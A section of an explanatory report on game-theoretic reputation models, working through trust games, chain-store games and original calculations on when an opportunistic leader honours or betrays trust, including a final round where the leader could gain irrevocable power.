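This example uses p = 0.05, t = 0.5 and g = 2, so trusters start out 95 per cent sure that the leader is an opportunist. The figures below are an original calculation from the rules above, not results from a published paper. The last column gives the probability, judged before play begins, that an opportunist will betray in that round.

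| Rounds left | Reputation p | Chance of trust | Chance that an opportunist honours, given trust | Chance of betrayal in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3% |

The rows from four rounds left onwards show the reputation of a leader who has been trusted, and has honoured that trust, in every round so far.

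With six rounds left, an opportunist is certain to honour because p, at 0.05, is above 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. With five left, the threshold rises to 0.0625, which is above p. The overall chance of honouring is then 0.05/0.0625 = 0.8. Principled leaders account for 0.05 of that, so an opportunist must honour with probability 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79.

Raub and Buskens distinguish two ways repeated dealing can support trust: control, where the leader fears what others will do later, and learning, where others find out what the leader is like. Only control operates before the endgame, as in the long early phase of the prisoner's dilemma. During the endgame, others also learn about the leader, and four honoured rounds raise p from 0.05 to 0.5.

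As the last column shows, an opportunist betrays in the final round in only about one game in 300, which may surprise people who imagine it waiting until then. Most betrayals come with four or five rounds left. In 51 per cent of games with an opportunist, no betrayal happens, because a truster refuses first.

A principled leader does poorly too. The chance that trusters will rely on such a leader all the way to the end is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. A principled leader now loses their trust for most of the endgame because of the same doubt that kept an opportunist honest in the long early phase.

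### How long the endgame lasts

The endgame begins when tⁿ⁻¹ first exceeds p, so its length depends only on p and t. Wolitzky gives the equivalent result for the chain-store game, where the endgame lasts roughly log p divided by the log of the threshold, however long the whole game is.

What the trusters stand to lose matters a great deal, as these lengths show (again an original calculation):

| Loss from betrayal (L) | Trust threshold (t) | Endgame, p = 0.05 | Endgame, p = 0.01 | Endgame, p = 0.001 |
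|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 rounds | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 14 | 21 | 31 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 299 | 459 | 688 |

When L is large, the length is close to L times the natural logarithm of 1/p. Doubling what trusters could lose roughly doubles the endgame, while halving the prior adds only about 0.7 × L rounds. Selfish players are often said to cooperate until "near the end". That means the last five rounds if trusters lose as much from a betrayal as they gain from an honoured round, and the last 299 if they lose 99 times as much.

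The table also shows the shortest game in which trust can start. With p = 0.05 and t = 0.95, people would trust a leader at the beginning of a 59-round game but refuse throughout a 58-round game. Their opinion of the leader is the same in both, but only the longer game leaves enough later rounds to deter an opportunist from betraying them in the first round.

Even in a long endgame, trust usually ends within a few rounds rather than declining gradually over many. With g = 2, each truster after the first endgame round relies on the leader with probability 0.5, and after one refusal nobody relies on the leader again. Even a principled leader can expect only about two rounds of trust out of the 59.

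In this part of the solution, trusters trust more when the opportunist has more to gain from betrayal. If the payoff from betrayal, g, were 10 instead of 2, trusters in the endgame would trust with probability 0.9. In equilibrium they must randomise so that the opportunist is indifferent between betraying now and waiting, and an opportunist who could take 10 now needs a better chance of taking 10 later. The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to believe that real people would behave this way. The thresholds tⁿ do not depend on this result, since they contain only the trusters' own stakes.

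The rounds that count are those in which people can see the leader's record. In Frey and colleagues' game, two trusters each deal three times with the same person. A truster gets 30 points by refusing, 50 if the other player honours the trust and 0 if they do not, so trusting makes sense only if the chance of it being honoured is at least 0.6 (t = 0.6). If the trusters share what they see, the sequence has six rounds, and trust in the first requires a reputation of 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 per cent, so a prior of 5 per cent is just enough. If each sees only their own three rounds, the required reputation is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, and even a prior of 20 per cent is too low.

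### Why betrayal is spread over several rounds

Opportunists cannot all betray in the same round of the endgame, for the same reason that Row had to randomise near the end of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose five rounds are left in the worked example. If everyone expected opportunists to betray, one who honoured trust instead would be trusted until the end and could earn 4 + 2 = 6 rather than 2. If everyone expected them to honour trust, doing so would leave p at 0.05 and the next truster would refuse, so an opportunist would earn 2 by betraying at once and only 1 by honouring.

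The timing of a betrayal can look random to others even if the leader doesn't choose it at random. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, each firm follows a definite plan that depends on costs others cannot see. By the same reasoning, each opportunistic leader could have a definite breaking point that depends on how tempted they are, which others cannot see either, with the most tempted betraying first.

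The arrangement depends on one betrayal ending all trust. Kreps and Wilson concede that they made their model easy in this respect, and remark that the "power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility". If people forgave a first breach, an opportunist could betray once and lose little, and would have less reason to cooperate in the long phase before the endgame.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

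Kreps and Wilson also solve a chain-store game with uncertainty on both sides. The same rival can enter in every round, and the chain thinks there is a probability q that this rival is strong, meaning that it would rather enter and face a fight than stay out. A weak rival therefore has a reason to enter and put up with fights, hoping that the chain will take it for a strong one and give in.

The first side to yield reveals that it is weak. If the rival stays out once, the chain keeps it out until the end or nearly so, and if the chain accommodates once, the rival enters unopposed from then on. The two therefore fight a war of attrition, each accepting losses because the other may be about to give up.

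The solution is simplest when play is continuous. Let s be the time left. A weak chain loses 1 per unit of time by holding out and gains a × s if the rival gives in. It is indifferent between holding out and giving in only if the rival gives in at a rate of 1/(a × s). The rival loses 1 − b per unit of time and gains b × s if the chain gives in, so the chain must give in at a rate of (1 − b)/(b × s) to keep the rival indifferent. Both rates rise as time runs out, because the gain from winning shrinks and each side will hold out only if the other is more likely to give in. As long as neither side gives in, both reputations rise.

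The two reputations must also be in balance, with p equal to q raised to the power a(1 − b)/b. If a = 2 and b = 1/2, p must equal q², so a p of 0.04 requires a q of 0.2. A rival who starts with q = 0.1 is at a disadvantage and gives in immediately with probability 1/2. If it enters, q doubles to 0.2 and the contest begins. The chance that both are still holding out halfway through is about 0.35. If neither has yielded when 4 per cent of the time remains, both must be strong.

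When only the chain had a reputation to protect, it could keep rivals out for most of the game without a fight. When both sides have one, they do fight. Once the contest is in balance, a weak player on either side expects to gain nothing from it, because the costs of holding out cancel the value of winning. Milgrom and Roberts think this model comes close to describing the price wars between the coffee brands Folger's and Maxwell House in the eastern United States.

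The contest arises only if both sides have a long future. Kreps and Wilson also consider a series of identical rivals who each get one chance to enter. The first, if weak, nearly always stays out, because it would take the loss from a bluff that could help only the others. Members of the public who each deal with a leader separately may be in a similar position. A board or legislature that deals with the same leader for years has more reason to build a reputation for withdrawing support after any breach, which gives the leader a reason to test whether it would. Kreps and Wilson did not solve a trust game of that kind, and Wolitzky describes games with two long-lived reputation-builders as "subtle and not well-understood".

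## What a patient player can secure, and what weakens it

The results so far depend on which kinds of player people think they might be facing, and allowing for a different kind can make almost any outcome possible. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided much of this dependence by working out only the least that a player who might be principled could end up with, rather than how everyone would play.

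In their model, one long-lived player meets an endless sequence of opponents. Each opponent plays once, knows all earlier play and cares only about their own round. The long-lived player's Stackelberg action is the fixed action they would choose if they could publicly bind themselves to it, and the Stackelberg payoff is what they would get if opponents then responded in their own interest. Opponents believe there is a probability p, possibly tiny, that they face a committed type who takes this action in every round. The theorem is that a patient enough opportunist gets nearly the Stackelberg payoff, or more, in every Nash equilibrium.

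When everyone knows the player is an opportunist, patience makes more outcomes possible, including bad ones. Wolitzky points out that if others have a little doubt about this, more patience narrows the range of predicted outcomes.

### Counting surprises

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the theorem with what they call the product-choice game. A firm chooses high or low effort, and at the same moment a customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

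| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gets 1 more from low effort, so in a single round it chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and the firm gets 1. If the firm could commit to high effort, customers would buy the customised product and the firm would get 2, its pure Stackelberg payoff. In the endless game, payoffs are per-round averages that weight earlier rounds more heavily. If everyone knows the firm is an opportunist, a patient firm can average anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium.

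Now suppose customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm always exerts high effort (p = 0.01). An opportunistic firm can copy that behaviour, so in equilibrium it must earn at least what copying would bring.

A customer chooses the standard product only if they think the probability of high effort is 0.5 or less. If the firm then makes high effort, its new reputation p is, by Bayes' rule, the old one divided by that probability, so p at least doubles. Six doublings take p from 0.01 to 0.64, and a seventh would take it above 1, which is impossible. So at most six customers can choose the standard product while the firm keeps up high effort.

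In the worst case these are the first six customers. The firm gets 0 from each of them and 2 from everyone after that, for an average of 2δ⁶. This is 1.88 if δ = 0.99 and 1.06 if δ = 0.9 (an original calculation). The averages differ because the first six rounds carry 6 per cent of the total weight when δ = 0.99 and 47 per cent when δ = 0.9.

The largest possible number of surprises is log p divided by the log of the probability at which customers start to trust. The same formula gives the approximate length of the endgame in the chain-store and trust games. In both cases, it counts the steps it takes for a reputation to rise from p to certainty when each step multiplies it by the same factor.

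The argument also works when there is a last round. If the product-choice game has 100 rounds, no discounting and p = 0.01, the firm can get at least 2 × 94 = 188 by copying the committed type, compared with 100 if everyone knows it is an opportunist.

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, gives a simpler bound for equilibria in which nobody randomises. Either an opportunist would always make high effort, or there is a first round in which everyone expects it to lapse. If the firm makes high effort in that round, customers conclude that it is the committed type. One bad round is therefore enough to establish its reputation, and the firm gets at least 2δ, however small p was. Building a reputation takes more rounds when customers think an opportunist might also have behaved well, because good behaviour is then weaker evidence of commitment.

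### The entropy bound

*Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) replaced the count with a formula that also applies when people see the player's actions imperfectly. The formula uses relative entropy, which measures how badly someone predicts events on average when their probabilities are wrong. If an event x has true probability P(x) and someone gives it probability Q(x), the relative entropy is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible events. It is zero only when the person's probabilities are all correct.

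For a firm that always makes high effort, this sum is −ln h, where h is the probability customers gave to high effort. After a run of high effort, the firm's reputation is p divided by the product of the h values, and it can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms shows that the prediction errors over the whole game total at most −ln p, which is 4.6 for p = 0.01. Each customer who chooses the standard product adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to that total, so again at most six can do so.

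With discounting, the average prediction error is at most e = −(1 − δ) ln p, and the firm's guarantee in the product-choice game is 2(1 − e/ln 2). The next table, also an original calculation, compares this with the direct count:

| Prior p | Most surprises | Count, δ = 0.9 | Entropy, δ = 0.9 | Count, δ = 0.99 | Entropy, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.34 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
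| 0.01 | 6 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 1.83 | 1.80 |

With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, the entropy bound guarantees the firm 1.87 of a possible 2. With δ = 0.9 it guarantees only 0.67, which is less than the firm can get by always making low effort (at least 1). Even the direct count guarantees only 0.06 more than that low-effort payoff of 1. A small chance of being principled therefore helps a firm that cares about the next hundred rounds, but hardly helps one that cares only about the next ten.

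The guarantee depends only on the logarithm of the prior p, so patience matters much more than p does. When δ = 0.99, cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the guarantee by about 0.13.

### What people come to believe

Of everything people believe about the firm's possible types, only p affects the bound. Mailath mentions that customers may also suspect the firm exerts high effort only in even rounds, or that it will behave well until some date and exert low effort from then on. Neither suspicion changes the limit, as long as customers give some probability to a firm that exerts high effort in every round. The theorem guarantees nothing if the only alternative to an opportunist is a firm that always exerts low effort.

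This robustness has a drawback for anyone hoping to learn what a leader is like. Wolitzky stresses that a player who keeps taking the Stackelberg action convinces others that they will take it in the next round, but not necessarily that they are committed to it. Someone who plans to take the action only until a certain date has the same record, up to that date, as someone who will always take it. People who deal with the leader only once don't need to tell the two apart, unless their round comes after that date.

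### When people see only results

Customers often can't observe effort. Suppose they see only whether a meal is good, which happens two-thirds of the time after high effort and one-third of the time after low effort. Suppose also that they know the firm is an opportunist and can see what earlier customers bought. Mailath and Samuelson report that the only sequential equilibrium outcome is then low effort in every round, however patient the firm is. Bad meals happen too often for customers to punish them without destroying the value of cooperation.

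Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended their theorem to such cases. A patient firm that might be committed to high effort can again secure nearly 2, as long as average results differ enough to distinguish high effort from low. Uncertainty about the firm's type therefore supports an outcome that patience alone could not.

It takes much longer, though, because a single good meal is weak evidence of effort. A customer can be wrong about the firm's effort while making only a small error about the meal, so the critical error falls from 0.69 to about 0.057, roughly a twelfth as large. With p = 0.01, the guarantee at δ = 0.99 drops from 1.87 to 0.37, and it recovers to 1.84 only at δ = 0.999 (an original calculation).

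The extension also covers types who randomise. In this game, the most profitable reputation is for making high effort slightly more than half the time, which is just often enough for customers to buy the customised product. A firm with that reputation could earn nearly 2.5, compared with 2 for a firm that always makes high effort. If people think such types possible, a patient opportunist can secure the higher payoff.

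### How an opportunist behaves while earning the guarantee

In a game with no last round, the theorem sets a minimum for the opportunist's payoff. The opportunist can always copy the committed type, so anything it does instead must yield at least as high a payoff. The theorem doesn't predict when a betrayal will happen or show that the opportunist will behave like the committed type.

Li and Pei (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how rarely a patient opportunist might take the Stackelberg action when people see every past action. They imagine a planner who chooses the player's behaviour, provided that opponents respond in their own interest and the player gets at least the Stackelberg payoff. As δ approaches 1, the lowest frequency of the Stackelberg action in any equilibrium is the lowest the planner can arrange. Any frequency between that minimum and 100 per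 cent can also occur in equilibrium.

For the product-choice game above, the formula implies that the firm makes high effort at least one-third of the time (an original calculation). In the worst case, with rounds weighted by discounting, customers buy the customised product two-thirds of the time. The firm makes high effort in half of those rounds and earns an average of 2.5 across them. In the remaining third, customers buy the standard product and the firm makes low effort, earning 1. Its overall average is 2, the same as if it had always made high effort.

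The customers average 1.33 in this equilibrium, where a reliable firm would have given them 3. That is no more than they would have got by buying the standard product every time, so trusting the firm has gained them nothing. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) also mentions some equilibria in which the patient player rarely takes the committed action and opponents get only what they could have secured for themselves.

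Li and Pei build such equilibria by alternating two phases. Customers first trust a firm that sometimes cheats, which pushes the firm's average payoff above the Stackelberg payoff. They then withdraw trust until the average falls back. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent punishment.

A firm may have to exert high effort more often if its customers are more demanding. If they bought the customised product only when the probability of high effort was at least 0.9, and the firm's payoffs stayed the same, the minimum would rise from 33 per cent of the time to 82 per cent. Li and Pei suggest that a policy-maker could make customers more demanding by subsidising the cheaper product. When people have a good alternative to trusting someone, that person has to behave well more often to keep the same income.

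### When refusal hides the leader's choice

In the product-choice game, a wary customer still buys something, and the next customer still learns how much effort the firm made. In the trust game, if a player refuses to trust the leader, later players don't learn what the leader would have done. Fudenberg and Levine noted in 1989 that their theorem needs changing when moves are not simultaneous, because observers can then be unable to tell different strategies apart.

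Mailath and Samuelson use the purchase game to show how much this matters. A customer decides whether to buy, and the firm then chooses high or low effort. This is the trust game with g = 2 and L = 1, so the trust threshold is 0.5.

If customers think a firm would probably exert low effort, nobody buys, and the firm never gets a chance to prove them wrong. Mailath and Samuelson report that this can be a sequential equilibrium in which the firm's payoff is 0, however patient it is. For trust games in general, *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) concludes that the reputation theorems establish only that a patient player's payoff lies between 0 and the Stackelberg payoff.

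In the finite trust game, we can reason backward from the last round to show that early trusters will rely on a leader if enough rounds remain. If the game has no last round, we can't reason this way, and it also becomes possible that trusters never rely on the leader.

People may also fail to see a leader's conduct because the leader has hidden it. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that is either honest or opportunistic. An honest firm always supplies high quality and keeps its full record, while an opportunist can erase parts of its record at a low cost. A short, clean record may then belong to an honest newcomer or to an old opportunist who has erased the rest. The opportunist still has reason to build a reputation for a while. But if firms last long enough, its expected payoff at the start is close to the lowest that customers could force on it, so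 reputation brings it almost nothing.

### When the other side also looks ahead

The surprise argument relies on each opponent playing only once, so that an opponent who expects the Stackelberg action plays their best response to it. Someone who will face the same player again must also consider how their response affects later rounds, and in that case the theorem can fail completely.

Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from Klaus Schmidt. Row's payoff comes first:

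| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row would like to commit to Top, since Column's best response is Left and both would get 10. Column thinks Row could be one of three types: an opportunist (probability 0.8), a player who always plays Top (0.1), or an enforcer (0.1). The enforcer plays Top as long as Column alternates between Left and Right. If Column breaks the pattern, the enforcer plays Bottom forever.

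In one equilibrium, Row plays Top in every round and Column alternates. Column gets 10 and 9 in turn, an average of about 9.5. Playing Left every time would earn Column 10 a round against an opportunist or a committed Row, but at most 1 against the enforcer, for an expected 9.1. Column therefore keeps alternating, and Row gets 10 and −7 in turn, an average of only about 1.5. Neither more patience nor a longer record helps Row, because all three types have played Top in every round so far.

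Column is certain what Row will do next as long as Column carries on as before, but cannot learn how Row would react to a change. A board that has worked with a chief executive for years may be in a similar position. It has seen how the executive behaves under the present arrangement, which is weak evidence of how they would behave if the board gave them more power or took some away.

Economists have found several conditions that restore a guarantee when the long-lived player is much more patient than the other side. One is that the action the player wants to be known for already holds the other side to its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept. The other side then has nothing worse to fear and may as well respond in its own interest. This condition suits a player who wants a reputation for toughness. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the pure Stackelberg action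 is to defect, so the guarantee is worth 0. The condition does not cover a reputation for good faith, because good faith benefits the other side. In the product-choice game, high effort leaves the customer far above their minmax payoff, and Mailath and Samuelson conclude that the argument is no use there.

Wolitzky describes two other conditions that restore a guarantee. If each side sees the other's actions with some error, accidents occasionally trigger every reward and punishment in a player's strategy, so the other side eventually learns the whole strategy and not just the usual action. A guarantee also returns if people think the player might be a type who punishes opponents who don't respond in their own interest. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* finds that, without such conditions, a player who might always take the same action still has a guaranteed minimum, but it is generally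 lower than Fudenberg and Levine's.

When both sides are equally patient, even shared interests may not be enough to secure cooperation. Wolitzky gives a game, from a 1997 theorem by Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas, in which two players each get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to B. Even so, the game has equilibria in which both get almost nothing, because insisting on B until the other player joins in can take a long time. The more convincing a player needs, the longer they hold out, and the longer the other would have to keep choosing B and getting 0.

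### Why reputations fade

When people see every action, an opportunist can keep a reputation for ever. They never lapse, because one lapse would reveal their type and end all trust. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this stops being true when people see only noisy results. If any action can lead to any result, but enough results would let people tell which action was being taken, people will almost surely learn the opportunist's type eventually. The exception is a reputation for behaviour the opportunist would keep up even if everyone knew their type.

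The reason is easiest to see when everyone's actions depend only on the firm's current reputation. Suppose customers were sure that even an opportunist would make high effort today. They would then blame a bad meal on luck and keep the same opinion of the firm. But then an opportunist would lose nothing by making low effort, so customers can't be sure it will make high effort. An opportunist must therefore make low effort at least some of the time, and over many rounds customers learn from the results that it is an opportunist.

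In general, customers who have watched a firm for long enough form an opinion that one more result will hardly change. A small lapse by the firm then does almost no damage to its reputation, so the more secure the reputation is, the more tempting the lapse becomes. The firm keeps lapsing, and the lapses add up until customers learn what kind of firm it is.

This is compatible with the guarantee of nearly 2 for a patient firm, because the two results concern different stretches of time. The guarantee applies to an average in which the early rounds carry most of the weight, while the reputation may fade long after that. In the example with good and bad meals, Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient firm expects an average above 1.75 at the start, yet will almost certainly end up making low effort in every round. The customers who arrive late fare worst, but those rounds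 have little effect on the firm's average. The theorem of Cripps and colleagues does not specify how long the reputation will last.

A reputation can survive if something keeps renewing people's uncertainty. Wolitzky reports that if there is a fixed chance in each round that a new player takes over, with a type drawn afresh, the guarantee holds at every stage of the game, not only at the start. The bound is weaker, however, because p must be multiplied by the chance of replacement. With p = 0.01 and a replacement every thousand rounds on average, the bound is the same as for a prior of one in 100,000. The shortfall from the Stackelberg payoff depends only on the logarithm of the prior, so it is about 2.5 times as large, which is tolerable for a patient player.

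Short memories also renew uncertainty, but an opportunist can exploit them. In a model that Wolitzky attributes to Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, people see only the last few rounds of a leader's record. Their trust grows gradually after each betrayal, and an opportunist always betrays them again once the visible record is completely clean, so the cycle repeats for ever.

### When outside news reveals the leader's type

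The discussion so far has assumed that people learn about a leader only from how the leader treats them. But they may also learn from other sources, such as former colleagues, leaks or audits. One might expect a patient opportunist to give up on reputation then, since people will eventually learn the truth regardless.

Mailath and Samuelson show that some of the guarantee survives in the product-choice game. Suppose customers get news after every round that points to the firm's true type with a fixed probability above one-half. If the news is right 60 per cent of the time, a very patient opportunist can still secure a payoff of about 1.77. At 70 per cent the figure is about 1.02, hardly more than the 1 it gets without any reputation (original calculations from their formula). Part of the guarantee remains because high effort still surprises customers who have come to expect low effort, and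 each surprise undoes much of the news's effect on their beliefs.

A firm might do better than its guaranteed minimum, so a low guarantee does not prove that reputation fails. Dilmé and Kolb settled the question for the chain store with a known last round by solving the game exactly. In their model, news about the chain's type arrives in every round, and a weak chain gains v whenever a rival stays out and loses x whenever it fights. Without news, even a chain with a very low reputation can keep out all the early rivals if it is reasonably patient and the game is long enough. With news, it can do so only if x is at or below a certain threshold. Above the threshold, a chain that starts with a low enough reputation faces entry from the first round, however many rounds the game has. As the game gets longer, the share of rounds in which a weak chain faces entry approaches 100 per cent.

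The threshold comes from comparing the cost of a fight with the deterrence it buys. Let b again be the reputation that would deter a rival in the last round. In a long game, a fight lifts a low reputation to about 1/b times the level at which rivals enter, or twice that level if b = 1/2. If the chain is really weak, the news tends to push its reputation back down. Let τ be the round, counted from the fight, in which the reputation first falls back to the entry level. The fight has then kept rivals out for τ − 1 rounds. For a chain that hardly discounts the future, the threshold is

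x̄ = v × (E[τ] − 1),

where E[τ] is the expected value of τ for a weak chain.

More patience eventually stops helping because a weak chain can expect a fight to bring only a finite number of quiet rounds before news reveals that it is weak. Keeping rivals out for ever would be worth an enormous amount to a very patient chain, but a weak chain can't expect one fight to do that. If a fight costs more than the quiet rounds are worth, it will not fight just to protect its reputation.

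In Dilmé and Kolb's numerical example, v = 1, x = 5 and b = 1/2. A strong chain's signals average 1 and a weak chain's average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. After one signal, someone who began with no idea of the chain's type would guess it correctly only about 63 per cent of the time. Even with signals this noisy, a fight gains a weak chain fewer than five quiet rounds on average, so it is not worth its cost of 5. If fighting cost only 2, a sufficiently patient chain could again deter everyone early in a long game (this report's calculations from their bounds).

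E[τ] depends on how fast the news lowers a reputation, which relative entropy also measures. The expected time is the distance the reputation has to fall, on a logarithmic scale, divided by the relative entropy between the signals of the two types. This distance includes an allowance for how far the last piece of news takes the reputation past the entry level. The 1982 result returns when the news contains almost no information about the type, and Selten's returns when the news reveals the type almost completely.

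A similar comparison should apply to an opportunistic leader, although Dilmé and Kolb did not solve a trust game. A leader who honors people's trust gives up the extra gain from betraying them now, in exchange for trust that lasts only until other evidence exposes the leader. If exposure is likely to come soon anyway, the leader has less reason to honor that trust. This doesn't justify keeping people uninformed, because news in the chain-store game leaves the rivals better off on average. They can enter when they learn that the chain is probably weak. Similarly, people could refuse a leader whom the news had exposed, if they still had the power to do so.

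The chain fails partly because the last round is known. If the same game had no end, and the chain lost less by fighting than it gained by deterring every future rival, full deterrence would be an equilibrium however informative the news was. The chain would fight and rivals would stay out because everyone expected this, even after rivals had become almost certain that the chain was weak. With a known end, those expectations fail in the last round and then in each earlier one, so the chain can rely only on its reputation.

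## When the last round is worth more than all the others

The solutions so far assume the same stakes in every round. A leader close to irrevocable power faces a long run of ordinary dealings, followed by one in which betrayal gains the leader more than all the others combined and does everyone else far more harm. The Bayes step that Kreps and Wilson used for the chain-store game also solves this kind of trust game. The extension below, including the numbers for Cases A and B, is an original calculation, not a published result.

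### A threshold for each round

The trust threshold with n rounds left, tₙ, is still L/(1 + L), where L is the truster's loss from betrayal as a multiple of the gain from honoured trust. L may now differ from round to round.

The equal-stakes derivation carries over, except that each round now brings in its own threshold. With two rounds left and p below t₁, honoured trust must lift p to t₁, so the overall chance of honouring is p/t₁. The current truster needs that chance to be at least t₂, which means that p must be at least t₁ × t₂. With n rounds left, trust therefore requires

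p ≥ t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ.

An opportunist honours for certain as long as p is at least the product of the later rounds' thresholds, t₁ × … × tₙ₋₁. With equal stakes, every threshold is t, so the product is tⁿ⁻¹, as in the earlier rule.

The rule assumes that an opportunist has reason to wait, because the extra gain from betraying now is no larger than what betrayal would bring in the next round. That holds whenever stakes stay level or rise, but it can fail when they drop.

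The formula depends only on the ratio of the trusters' possible loss to their possible gain, so if both grew a hundredfold in the last round, t₁ would not change. Trusting someone in the last round becomes harder when the possible loss grows by a larger factor than the possible gain.

### Case A: people can still refuse

Suppose p = 0.05. In every round but the last, trusters lose as much from betrayal as they gain from honoured trust (L = 1, so the threshold t is 0.5), and an opportunist gets 1 by honouring trust and 2 by betraying it. In the last round, L is 99, so t is 0.99, and an opportunist gets 1,000 by betraying.

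| Rounds left | Reputation p | Chance of trust | Chance that an opportunist honours, given trust | Chance that an opportunist betrays in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 30 million |

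As in the equal-stakes table, the later rows assume an unbroken record of honoured trust, and the last column is judged before play begins.

The steepest step is from two rounds left to one, where honoured trust has to double the leader's reputation from 0.495 to 0.99. For that to happen, leaders must honour trust with an overall probability of 0.5. Principled leaders account for 0.495 of that 0.5, which leaves 0.005 for opportunists, who make up 0.505 of the leaders at that point. An opportunist who gets this far and is trusted again therefore betrays about 99 times in 100, for a gain of 2, even though a prize of 1,000 is one round away.

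They give up so large a prize because they almost certainly wouldn't get it. The last truster must trust just often enough to make them indifferent between taking 2 now and taking 1 now plus a chance at 1,000, so that chance is one in a thousand. A leader who really is principled faces the same odds, with a 1 in 16 chance of keeping people's trust through the second-to-last round and about a 1 in 16,000 chance of keeping it to the end.

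No real person could adjust their trust to one part in a thousand, but the results depend little on that precision. If the last truster refused everyone, the earlier rounds would become the equal-stakes example with p = 0.05, which has a five-round endgame, and the figures in the table would hardly change. One ruinous round at the end adds only one round to the endgame, while making every round equally dangerous would extend it to 299 rounds.

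The size of the prize has even less effect. If it rises from 1,000 to a million, the last truster relies on the leader one time in a million instead of one time in a thousand. The prize multiplied by the chance of getting it is still 1, so the opportunist behaves exactly as before in every earlier round.

### Case B: nobody can refuse

Now suppose the payoffs stay the same but the last truster has no choice. If the leader has betrayed someone earlier, people have already removed them. Otherwise, the leader can act in the last round whether or not anyone relies on them.

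With two rounds left, an opportunist gets 2 by betraying and 1 + 1,000 by honouring, so they honour. They honour in every earlier round for the same reason. Trusters know this and rely on the leader every time. Since both types behave alike until the last round, p is still 0.05 when it arrives, and the probability of betrayal in that round is 0.95.

A hundred honoured rounds would not change that figure. The leader's good conduct also doesn't depend on doubt about the leader's type. Even if people were certain that the leader was an opportunist (p = 0), they would still get faithful service until the end, provided they really would remove the leader for a lapse. Without removal, an opportunist would betray in the early rounds and still collect the prize.

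The prize can even make early trust easier. An opportunist with a discount factor δ of 0.4 is too impatient to honour trust in the equal-stakes game. In Case B, the same person honours it whenever nine or fewer rounds are left, because the prize of 1,000 is close enough to matter. Trusters would refuse at first and start to rely on the leader as the end came near, and an observer might well conclude that the leader had matured. This is the reverse of what happens in the equal-stakes endgame.

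Case B doesn't explain why people who can remove a leader would let the last round happen. At p = 0.05, relying on the leader in that round is worth 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 99 to them, or about −94. Anyone who foresaw this loss, would bear it and could prevent it would remove the leader beforehand, even if the leader had a clean record. For that person, the game is Case A with an earlier end, at the last round in which removal still works.

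Case B therefore requires more than a last round that no one can stop. The earlier trusters may each care only about their own dealings, as in the models so far, or they may not see the last round coming. Or they may only be able to replace the leader with another from the same pool, which helps them only if the current leader has been exposed. Which case better describes the position of the head of an AI company depends on who could still stop that person, and how late they could do it.

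Other reputation results are also sensitive to how a game ends. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that assumptions about when play ends for good can distort the standard payoff predictions for the chain-store and product-choice games.

### When refusal might fail

Cases A and B are extremes, and most real arrangements would lie between them. Suppose the last truster can refuse, but with probability f the refusal fails, because the leader ignores it or the people who should enforce it don't. Nobody learns whether it works until the last round.

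With two rounds left, an opportunist now gets 2 by betraying and at least 1 + 1,000f by honouring, so honouring is better if f is above 0.001. In that case an opportunist honours every round before the last, so those rounds reveal nothing and p stays at 0.05. The last truster refuses, and the refusal fails with probability f. If f is 1 per cent, an opportunist betrays in the last round in 1 game in 100, compared with 1 in 30 million in Case A.

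The size of the prize determines how reliable refusal has to be. A prize of 1,000 requires a failure rate below one in a thousand, and a prize of a million requires one below one in a million. If refusal meets that standard, most opportunists who betray do so early and for small gains. If it falls even slightly short, they all wait until the last round. The harm they do there still depends on how often refusal fails, so a veto that falls just short can protect people quite well in the last round without helping them find out whom they are dealing with.

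The same thing happens if the last truster is slightly too generous. Even if they relied on leaders with a perfect record only one time in a hundred, an opportunist would have an expected payoff of 10 from waiting.

### Cashing in before the end

The round with the highest stakes need not come last. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Accurate information and useful services build credibility, so an enemy has a reason to supply them for a time. The theory also describes when the enemy gains more by exploiting that credibility.

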